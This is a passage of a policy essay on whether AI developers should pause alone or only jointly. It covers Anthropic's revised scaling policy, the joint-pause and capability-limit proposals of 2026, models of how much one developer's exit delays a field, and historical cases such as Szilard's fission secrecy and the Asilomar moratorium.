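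Many people understood the policy as firmer than that. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one reader remembered Anthropic employees describing it as an explicit commitment and saying that outsiders should hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It began using these filters in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. But Anthropic never had to pause under the policy, so nobody found out whether the company would have kept its central promise when doing so would hurt the company.

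### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

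In its announcement, Anthropic added more practical reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And one company might be unable to achieve some safeguards for more advanced models, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

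Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* quotes him telling *Time* magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". NDTV also noted that the US defense secretary had just given the company a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. The timing invites suspicion, but Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before that deadline.

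Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, thinks the old one had also begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. If staff found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to stop or slow down, which would do the company great harm and bring little visible benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. A pledge has this defect when the company that makes it also judges whether its conditions have been met, because a heavier penalty for finding danger gives the company more reason not to find it.

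Karnofsky also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the current race, but for nearly the opposite reason to Carlsmith. Carlsmith thinks some rivals might prefer restraint if they could trust one another, whereas Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a lone pause as an opportunity. Both could be right, since the governments of two powerful countries may be in a stag hunt while some of the companies inside them want to race regardless.

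Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic had paused alone in the political climate of early 2026, hoping to persuade governments, it would instead have looked deluded and helped its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He adds that the leader of a race is usually the most credible party to propose a joint slowdown, so a company that has fallen behind may find it harder to win support for one. He can imagine stopping alone one day, but he doubts that anyone can specify the circumstances well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

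This is a good argument against an unconditional pledge but not against a conditional one, because a conditional pledge would not bind Anthropic while reckless companies were close behind it.

### What the new policy promises

Anthropic kept some conditional commitments in an appendix to the new policy. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which the company defines roughly as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

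If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In Carlsmith's phrase, this is a promise to burn a lead, and it lapses when Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. If instead there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that its model is safe, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection and will delay until it does. If a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

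Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless competitor is level with it or slightly behind, which is the case people worry about most. Its promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful, so one careless company cancels it. Because developers are so secretive, a critic can reasonably suspect that Anthropic has chosen conditions that will never be met.

Karnofsky sees the appendix as a way to signal intentions and says that solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism. He opposes stricter wording because Anthropic often cannot tell how capable or well protected its competitors' models are, particularly those the competitors use only internally. If Anthropic promised to pause whenever it lacked this evidence, it might have to pause at great expense when nobody thought doing so was a good idea.

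The disagreement is partly about what a developer should do when it does not know whether its competitors will hold back. Anthropic carries on unless it has positive evidence about them. That standard would be too demanding in the example of the two countries. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth about 0.51 and racing 0.44, but few people would call 60 per cent strong evidence. A developer that waits for near certainty will miss some chances to stop together with its competitors. A larger number of competitors, or a few who do not believe in the risk, would justify a higher standard.

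### The cost of a broken promise

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change before it needed to break the old policy, and he thanks it for doing so. But he also thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another, even if the company had a good reason.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, combines these judgements in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He considers the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it, so the company was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking its word. Habryka wants Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a pause. But he thinks it would be strange to stop because of the policy, since people would conclude that the company had restricted itself by accident and now wanted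 to restrict everyone else.

The stag hunt illustrates the damage. Suppose a competitor will wait only if it is at least 41 per cent sure that Anthropic will keep a promise to hold back. If Anthropic's reversal lowers that confidence from 60 to 35 per cent, the competitor will race instead of waiting. The reversal would then have made the race worse, even if no competitor would ever have responded to the original pledge.

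The size of this effect depends on how much people believed the pledge. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in a LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's post, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever given the policy the slightest credence. Competitors who were equally cynical lost no trust, because they had never believed the pledge.

Karnofsky replies that people should judge changes to such policies on their merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is wrong. He thinks no frontier company would pause for long because of a voluntary policy, and that it is better for regulators to know this. His argument would be more persuasive if Anthropic had presented the 2023 policy as an experiment that it expected to revise in this way. Companies can avoid the problem by stating their conditions at the start. Mowshowitz argues that a clear condition also gives others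 more reason to join, because they can see that their own restraint would make a difference.

### The call for a joint pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, and Jack Clark, one of its founders. The essay reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company was adding to its codebase. It also warned that AI systems might eventually design their own successors without human help, which could increase the risk of people losing control of them.

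Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development. According to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*, they wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. The participants would have to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would oversee it. A pause by one company would be easier to arrange but would mainly change who was in the lead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* summarises Anthropic's position as a willingness to slow down only if other leading laboratories verifiably did so too.

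This is consistent with the February policy. In both, Anthropic refuses to stop alone but says that it would accept restraint that others shared. In the June essay, it also admits that the means of sharing restraint do not exist yet, and plans for its institute to help develop them. Outsiders can check whether it follows through. By Hobbes's standard, a company that says it wants a joint pause should be working to make one possible, and it would look less sincere each year if it never got beyond calling for research.

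The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objects that detecting cheats would not be enough. Governments that complied would have no way to enforce a pause on a powerful state that refused, and even trying would involve surveillance and control of computing around the world. This objection is very strong if the state is in a prisoner's dilemma or does not believe in the risk, because it will then want to race even when everyone else has stopped. The objection is weaker in a stag hunt, where a state that can see that the others have stopped already has a reason to stop, so inspections may remove much of the need for enforcement.

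### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's proposal that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. According to do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. He warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, faster than people learn to monitor it.

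Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, developed the proposal in an essay on 30 November. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and they asked other developers to make the same commitment. Taken literally, this promise is unconditional, and it is easy to keep because OpenAI can decide for itself what counts as giving up control.

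Under the proposed collective limits, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and could raise the limits as safeguards and human abilities improved. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that common standards are meant to keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones. OpenAI cited its own decision in September to pause the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It said the pause had hurt its competitive position.

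When everyone pauses, the leader keeps its lead, but under a common limit on capability, the leader stops when it reaches the limit and the others may keep working until they catch up. Developers that are behind therefore give up little at first and have less reason to refuse, but the leader may lose its whole advantage before the limit rises. A leader that distrusts its competitors will want to know what happens when several of them reach the limit together.

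OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gave the correct next piece a one in four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower scores. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

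Diario TI also points out that the essay does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had also delayed his company's next training run by at least six weeks, proposed putting such decisions into law. Under his proposal, public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or release.

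The leading companies already had a voluntary agreement. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Altman suggested that a discussion of perplexity could further the accord's goal of common safety standards.

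### What each promise requires people to verify

| Scheme | What somebody has to check | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge of 2023 | Whether its own models have crossed a threshold and its safeguards are ready | Mainly Anthropic |
| Anthropic's appendix of February 2026 | How capable and how safe its competitors' best models are | Anthropic |
| The joint pause of June 2026 | Whether laboratories in several countries have really stopped | For the parties to agree |
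| OpenAI's limits of November 2026 | The capability of each laboratory's best model, and its progress in monitoring | Not stated |
| Amodei's proposed law | Whether each model passes safety tests | Public agencies or licensed third parties |

Conditional restraint requires more information than unconditional restraint. Under the 2023 pledge, Anthropic had to study only its own models, although it had a financial interest in the result. Under the 2026 appendix, it also has to assess models that competitors keep secret, and outsiders have to trust that it does so honestly.

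A joint pause would be harder to verify than a limit because inspectors would have to find secret training runs in several countries, but easier because they would not need to measure how intelligent a model was. Under OpenAI's scheme, they would need a fair test that used the same text for every laboratory, and none of the models could have seen that text in training. A developer near the limit would also have a motive to submit a weaker model than its best, so inspectors would need access to the models that companies use only internally.

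Imperfect verification can still be useful. Suppose you put the chance that a rival is holding back at 30 per cent, below the 41 per cent needed to justify restraint. An honest rival always passes inspection, and a cheat passes six times out of ten. If the rival passes, the chance that it is honest rises to about 42 per cent, and restraint becomes the better choice. Inspectors who miss most cheats could therefore still change the decision in a stag hunt, provided the two sides started with some trust.

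In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect inspection would not secure restraint, because a country that knows its rival has stopped still gains by racing. If both sides value a shared order at 0.5, for example, each gets 0.45 from joint restraint but 0.50 from racing alone. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed 0.10 to outweigh that gain of 0.05. Companies could face fines or lose their licences, but large states would have to penalise one another.

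Carlsmith mentions an unusual way for states to back a promise of conditional restraint: building their data centres where the other side could attack them if cooperation broke down. Each country would then have something to lose by cheating, even without a world government to punish it. But the agreement's safety would depend on how well the countries could tell a real violation from a false alarm.

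## How much a field slows when only some abstain

A technology arrives when the first developer finishes it. If some developers drop out, the simplest estimate of the delay is how much later the fastest remaining developer would finish than the fastest in the whole field. For example, if three developers would need 24, 27 and 36 months and the fastest drops out, the estimated delay is three months.

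| Who drops out | Technology arrives after | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 months | None |
| The leader | 27 months | 3 months |
| The second developer | 24 months | None |
| The third developer | 24 months | None |
| The leader and the second | 36 months | 12 months |
| The leader and the third | 27 months | 3 months |
| The second and the third | 24 months | None |
| All three | Never | Permanent |

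The second developer causes no delay by stopping alone, but if the leader has already stopped, it can add nine months of delay by stopping too. So it can be right that stopping alone would be pointless and still have a strong reason to join a pause that the leader proposes. The third developer makes no difference until both of the others have stopped, after which it alone determines whether development continues.

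Nobody knows arrival times this exactly. If the third developer has a 10 per cent chance of a breakthrough that would get it there in 18 months, six months before the leader, its stopping would delay the field by 0.6 months on average. The leader's stopping would then cause a slightly shorter average delay, because it would make no difference if the breakthrough happened. A developer that is far behind can therefore delay the field a little by stopping, but usually much less than the leader can.

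*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that the gap between the leading American developers seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months. On the simple estimate, one American company could delay the field by a few months at most, and only if it was in the lead. A law that stopped all the American companies would delay it by 6 to 12 months.

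### Spending a lead or dropping out

The leader in the example can delay the technology by two months and still arrive first, so dropping out would delay it by only one more month. The main reasons for dropping out must therefore be ones the table omits, such as refusing to take part in a wrong or hoping that rivals will respond.

But a developer can use only the lead it has, and Carlsmith warns that this lead may be small if everyone is racing, even if some are racing only to gain a lead they can use for safety. Suppose the leader speeds up for a year so that it could finish in 22 months, then waits two months. The technology still arrives after 24 months. The leader has moved some of its time to the end of the project, when there may be more to learn about the finished system, but it has not slowed the field. If its speedup frightens the second developer into hurrying too, the technology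 may arrive sooner.

A company can also lose some of its lead by holding back a finished product. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. But a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, so delaying a release does not necessarily delay the next model.

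### How rivals' arrival times change

The table treats each arrival time as fixed, but rivals learn from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. These laboratories can train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), copy techniques that have already worked, and buy training data a few months after the leaders for much less. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help.

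Suppose the second developer in the example has been learning from the leader in this way, and the leader stops today. After three months the second developer reaches the point where the leader stopped. The remaining work would take another 24 months at its former speed, but 30 months if it works at only 80 per cent of that speed without anyone to follow. The technology then arrives after 33 months instead of 27, so the leader's exit delays it by nine months instead of three.

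For the same reason, ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down alone and keep more of its lead than people expect. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The argument is weaker when the competitors are companies in the same city, because they are often close enough to the frontier to make the next discovery themselves.

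The leader's staff and customers may go to its rivals. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) says no company wants to slow down first because every week of delay lets competitors win over customers, investors and researchers. In the example, if staff from the leader made the second developer 12.5 per cent faster from the start, it would finish in 24 months and the leader's exit would cause no delay. If the second developer also lost the benefit of the leader's discoveries, it would need about 29 months. The leader can reduce its rival's gain from new staff by keeping its researchers and giving them safety work, which it cannot do if it closes.

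A successful leader may also attract money to the whole field. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", although he thinks it gives Anthropic more power to raise other companies' standards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is inducing others to race toward superintelligence, and that a company in second place could still influence other companies' standards. If investors fund the technology because of the leader's success, the leader's exit could slow everyone. If they are already convinced that the technology is worth funding, they will probably fund the second developer instead.

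Finally, the leader's exit may relieve the pressure on the second developer, which now has a nine-month lead over the third. If the second developer is cautious, it can use some or all of that lead for safety work, and the technology might not arrive for almost 36 months. If it is reckless, the technology will still arrive after 27 months. A leader considering dropping out therefore needs to know who is second and how that developer would behave in the lead.

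### Szilard and the fission papers

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to slow a rival's research by withholding discoveries from it. German chemists had just found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. He saw that if each split atom released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms, and a bomb might be possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was probably looking for the same neutrons, and raised the possibility of not publishing such results.

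Joliot did not reply. In March Szilard and Walter Zinn found the neutrons at Columbia University, as did a team that included Enrico Fermi. Both teams sent their papers to the *Physical Review* to establish when they had made the discovery, and asked the editor not to print them yet. Fermi went along with his colleagues, although he disliked secrecy and thought a bomb was a remote possibility. But on 18 March Joliot, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski published their evidence of the neutrons in *Nature*.

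Szilard's allies tried again when Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban to propose that physicists everywhere submit papers but delay publishing them. In Britain, Patrick Blackett expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Joliot's group answered that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because American newspapers already had news of related work in Washington. The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April. A week later the French published an estimate that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, which was too high but made a chain reaction look very plausible. Two days after that, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the prospect of a nuclear explosive.

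Szilard's plan had the same weakness as the leader's exit in the table. A result stays secret only until the first group publishes it, so the silence of several American physicists could delay the news only until Joliot published. Even if Joliot had agreed to stay silent, other laboratories knew about fission and could do the same experiment, so he might have delayed the news by only a few months.

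Secrecy worked better after war broke out. The French group deposited its later findings with the Academy of Sciences in a sealed envelope. In 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on a uranium-graphite reactor, and Louis Turner at Princeton held back one suggesting that ordinary uranium could be turned into a new material for fission. Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbed few neutrons. There were still lapses. In June, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson announced the discovery of element 93, a step on the way to plutonium. But by then Gregory Breit was organising a committee to which American journals would refer sensitive papers. This required the cooperation of a few editors rather than, as in Szilard's earlier effort, every physicist who might make the discovery.

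Withholding Fermi's graphite result may have mattered most. In 1941 Walther Bothe measured the absorption of neutrons in graphite for the German project and got a discouragingly high figure, probably because his graphite was impure. The Germans relied on heavy water instead, which was very scarce. Fermi's figure might have corrected the mistake. But other German scientists suspected the impurities, and army officials apparently thought purifying enough graphite would cost too much, so we cannot say how much withholding Fermi's result delayed the project.

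In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals. He concluded from their absence that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

Szilard stopped publishing but continued his research. In August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein warn President Roosevelt about the bomb, and he later worked on the Manhattan Project. He wanted the Allies to make faster progress than Germany. His partial success in 1940 is therefore evidence that a few people can slow a particular rival by withholding discoveries, but not that they can slow a whole field.

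### Catching up through better algorithms

A paused AI developer loses its lead faster when others find ways to do more with less computing power. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper uses 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It then compares models within families that Meta trained in the same way but with different amounts of computing power, to estimate how much capability the extra computing power added. It attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data.

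From this one can calculate how long a smaller developer needs to match a leader that has paused. If the leader trained its best model with R times the computing power that the follower has, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then

months to catch up = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

If g is 6, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power catches up in about 15 months, and one with a hundredth catches up in about 31. The hundredfold gap takes only twice as long to close as the tenfold gap because each year's progress multiplies what the follower can do.

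| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Follower with a tenth | Follower with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 31 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 18 months |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 14 months |

Ho and colleagues regard their estimate as highly uncertain, with a range from no fall to a 50-fold fall. Two of the three model families suggest a four- or fivefold fall, while the third, which they trust less, suggests a 20-fold fall. Carlsmith gives slower catch-up times because he relies on an earlier estimate of algorithmic progress. In the row for a threefold fall, a leader could pause for ten months longer before a developer with a tenth of its computing power caught up.

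The follower may also get more computers. If its computing power doubles every year while the requirement falls sixfold, it closes a tenfold gap in about 11 months instead of 15.

Anthropic's figures suggest that developers can improve their models without much larger training runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, though he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It also gives Kaplan's comparison of three successive Claude Sonnet models, which were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of a general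 capability index. The improvement came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

### Why a pause might slow the followers

The calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate after the leader stops, but the leader may have been making many of the discoveries. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need computing power, so a leader that switches off its computers reduces the number of experiments in the field. If it only stops training larger models and continues its research, its rivals may still benefit from what it publishes, while it keeps the rest for its own next model.

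China is a useful check on the calculation. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. If the computing power needed to match a given model falls sixfold each year, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power should be about 19 months behind. Growth in China's own computing power explains part of the shorter lag, and what its laboratories learn from American ones probably explains much of the rest. That help would run out if the Americans stopped, because there would be no new American models to copy.

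Small developers may also benefit less from new algorithms. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his made-up example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power might need longer than 31 months to catch up, because the sixfold average partly reflects gains it cannot yet use.

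Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on combinations of public training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. The models were tiny and the experiment left out reinforcement learning, so it does not refute the sixfold estimate. But it suggests that small developers improve more slowly when they have only public methods and data.

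Algorithmic progress could also speed up as AI systems do more of the research, since a follower with good models may find improvements faster than people used to. A leader that pauses training but still sells access to its best model could be helping its rivals do the research they need to catch up.

### Anthropic delays a training run

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights, the numbers that define a trained model, harder to steal. No incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic said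 it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are so close together. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it will make very little difference to when AI becomes dangerous. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the group's modelling gives a median effect of two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low.

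The group uses a simulation in which better AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. It measures how much the policy changes when the simulated systems reach a given level of ability, and it reports the median because its assumptions allow for a wide range of outcomes. A six-week delay shrinks to a few days because Anthropic is delaying one training run without stopping its research. In the meantime, its staff can test new algorithms in smaller experiments and improve existing models with reinforcement learning, then apply what they learn to the large run when it begins in January. According to UA.News, Amodei agrees that the smaller experiments will make up for some of the lost time but does not think they will make up for all of it.

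Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. A company that starts a training run six weeks late may well release the resulting model about six weeks late, which matters for sales, yet be only a few days behind in the research that leads to much more powerful systems. The estimate of two to three days is more relevant to the danger, but it depends heavily on the simulation's assumption about how much progress comes from research without large training runs. Kaplan's figures make it plausible that such research contributes substantially, but they do not show that it would make up for nearly all of a missing six weeks.

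Moving staff to safety work could have a larger effect than the delay if they stay there after January. Under the first-arrival model, if another company would have reached dangerous capabilities first, a delay at Anthropic postpones them only if it also slows that company.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also began experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for work on alignment, safety and security. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days.

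This rule is aimed at the loop in which each model helps build the next. Lifland estimates that if developers kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, they would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

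Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's simulation to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay exceeds a single wait because the rule applies to each successive AI model, but it is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their results are close to Lifland's, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both rely on the same simulation.

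Two weeks of waiting may therefore slow progress more than a six-week delay to one training run, if developers keep waiting. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, and only for itself. If a rival is three weeks behind and does not wait, then by the simple estimate Anthropic can delay the field by at most three weeks, however long it makes its own employees wait. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not gain that much time, even if they became law.

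### Checking the delay from outside

The blog techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date, they will not see pretraining begin, and Anthropic decides for itself when its security is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including a new flagship model on 9 November.

Yet the same blog gives a good reason to believe that Anthropic did postpone something. In a document filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a frontier model by more than a month. A false statement there could have serious legal consequences. The company also filed the document five weeks before the announcement, so it did not invent the delay for its November publicity. But investors could not check how firm the original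 date was, and a company could make any slow project look like restraint by announcing an early date and then missing it.

The waiting period is harder to check because it depends on why someone is using a model. Techtrenches.dev points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work, which may go ahead, and what counts as capabilities work, which must wait. An engineer who makes a model better at finding bugs in code could plausibly be doing either.

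Independent evaluators inside the company could help. Anthropic has begun working with some and has promised them roughly the same access as employees. They might then be able to compare training logs with the announced dates and look at what researchers did during the 14 days. Mowshowitz says the laboratories have so far given evaluators less access than this, partly to protect trade secrets. Even with full access, evaluators could not tell what Anthropic would have done without the policy unless the company had given them its training schedule before deciding whether to delay.

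## Whether one actor's restraint sets a precedent

A developer that can delay its field by only a few weeks may still hope that others will copy it. Its restraint sets a precedent if it makes others more likely to hold back later. That effect is hard to establish because developers who notice the same danger may hold back independently at about the same time.

### Five ways restraint can spread

Restraint can spread when one actor shows others that they could do the same without serious losses. A company may believe that long safety tests would ruin it until it sees a competitor run them and keep its customers. If the competitor's example is what persuades the company, we would expect it to wait for the competitor's results before copying the tests, and to lose interest if the competitor does badly. Maltais's argument that rich countries should cut emissions first relies on this kind of demonstration.

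Restraint can also become a professional norm, which people follow because their colleagues, journals and funders would otherwise shun them. The best evidence for a norm is that people condemn someone who breaks it, particularly when they would have benefited from doing the same. Nobody can break a rule against something that isn't possible yet, so such a rule hasn't been tested in this way.

Companies that compete for staff and customers may copy a rival's practice to avoid losing either. Evidence of this would be candidates or customers turning a company down because it lacked the practice, and the company then adopting it. Practices that outsiders can't observe should spread more slowly, since candidates can't choose an employer because of them.

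Lawmakers may use voluntary restraint as a template. A practice is easier to require when a few companies already follow it, because the others can hardly say it is impossible. The law would then probably resemble the voluntary practice in its details. It would also bind companies that never cared about the example, and it would stay in force even if the company that set the example changed its mind.

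Finally, restraint can reassure a rival that was racing out of fear, as in the stag hunt. Friendly statements are poor evidence that this has happened, since the rival can make them and keep racing. Restraint has worked only if the rival cuts back its own work, including the work it does in secret.

In all five cases, a common cause can be mistaken for influence. Suppose that after a scandal a rival would have a 40 per cent chance of adopting a safeguard on its own, and the leader's example raises that chance to 60 per cent. If the rival adopts the safeguard, there is only a one in three chance that the example made the difference. The case for influence is stronger when the rival copies an unusual detail that it probably would not have thought of itself.

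### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, known as recombinant DNA. Some of them worried about it early. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where the biochemist Paul Berg lectured on combining DNA from a bacterial virus and a monkey tumour virus. About 80 people then argued about the hazards until midnight.

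In April 1974 Berg and several colleagues, including James Watson, met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and drafted an open letter, which appeared in *Science* that July. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains, the letter asked scientists everywhere to stop giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics that their species did not already resist, and to stop linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen also signed, though they had developed the main technique for cloning genes and were among those with most to lose from a pause.

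Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was universally observed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Paul Berg (1995) used the same words in a retrospective. He was not a neutral witness, and a small breach in a private laboratory might have gone unnoticed, but nobody seems to have published a forbidden experiment.

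The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under containment rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. According to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then turned this approach into guidelines that every institution it funded had to follow, and private companies that took no NIH money complied voluntarily.

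Nobody broke the moratorium, and it ended as its organisers had planned. Competition put more strain on the NIH guidelines. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

MIRI's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), which introduces a study by Katja Grace, notes that people sometimes cite Asilomar as a case of scientists spotting a new technology's dangers and acting in time. The scientists did act in time, but the danger was much smaller than they had feared. Imperiale and Casadevall think the worries about Frankenstein-type microbes were greatly overstated, and the NIH relaxed many of its rules as evidence came in. The episode therefore shows that scientists can get a whole field to wait, but not that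 waiting prevented a disaster.

The recombinant DNA pause was also unusually easy to keep. Everyone knew its purpose and that a conference would soon review it. Boyer did not found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976, so investors were not yet pressing for results. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found just six historical cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI development, including Asilomar and Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret. Self-governance was more likely when the risks were salient, the field was small, the government seemed ready to step in, and journals or respected scientists supported it, all of which were true of recombinant DNA.

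### Nixon gives up biological weapons

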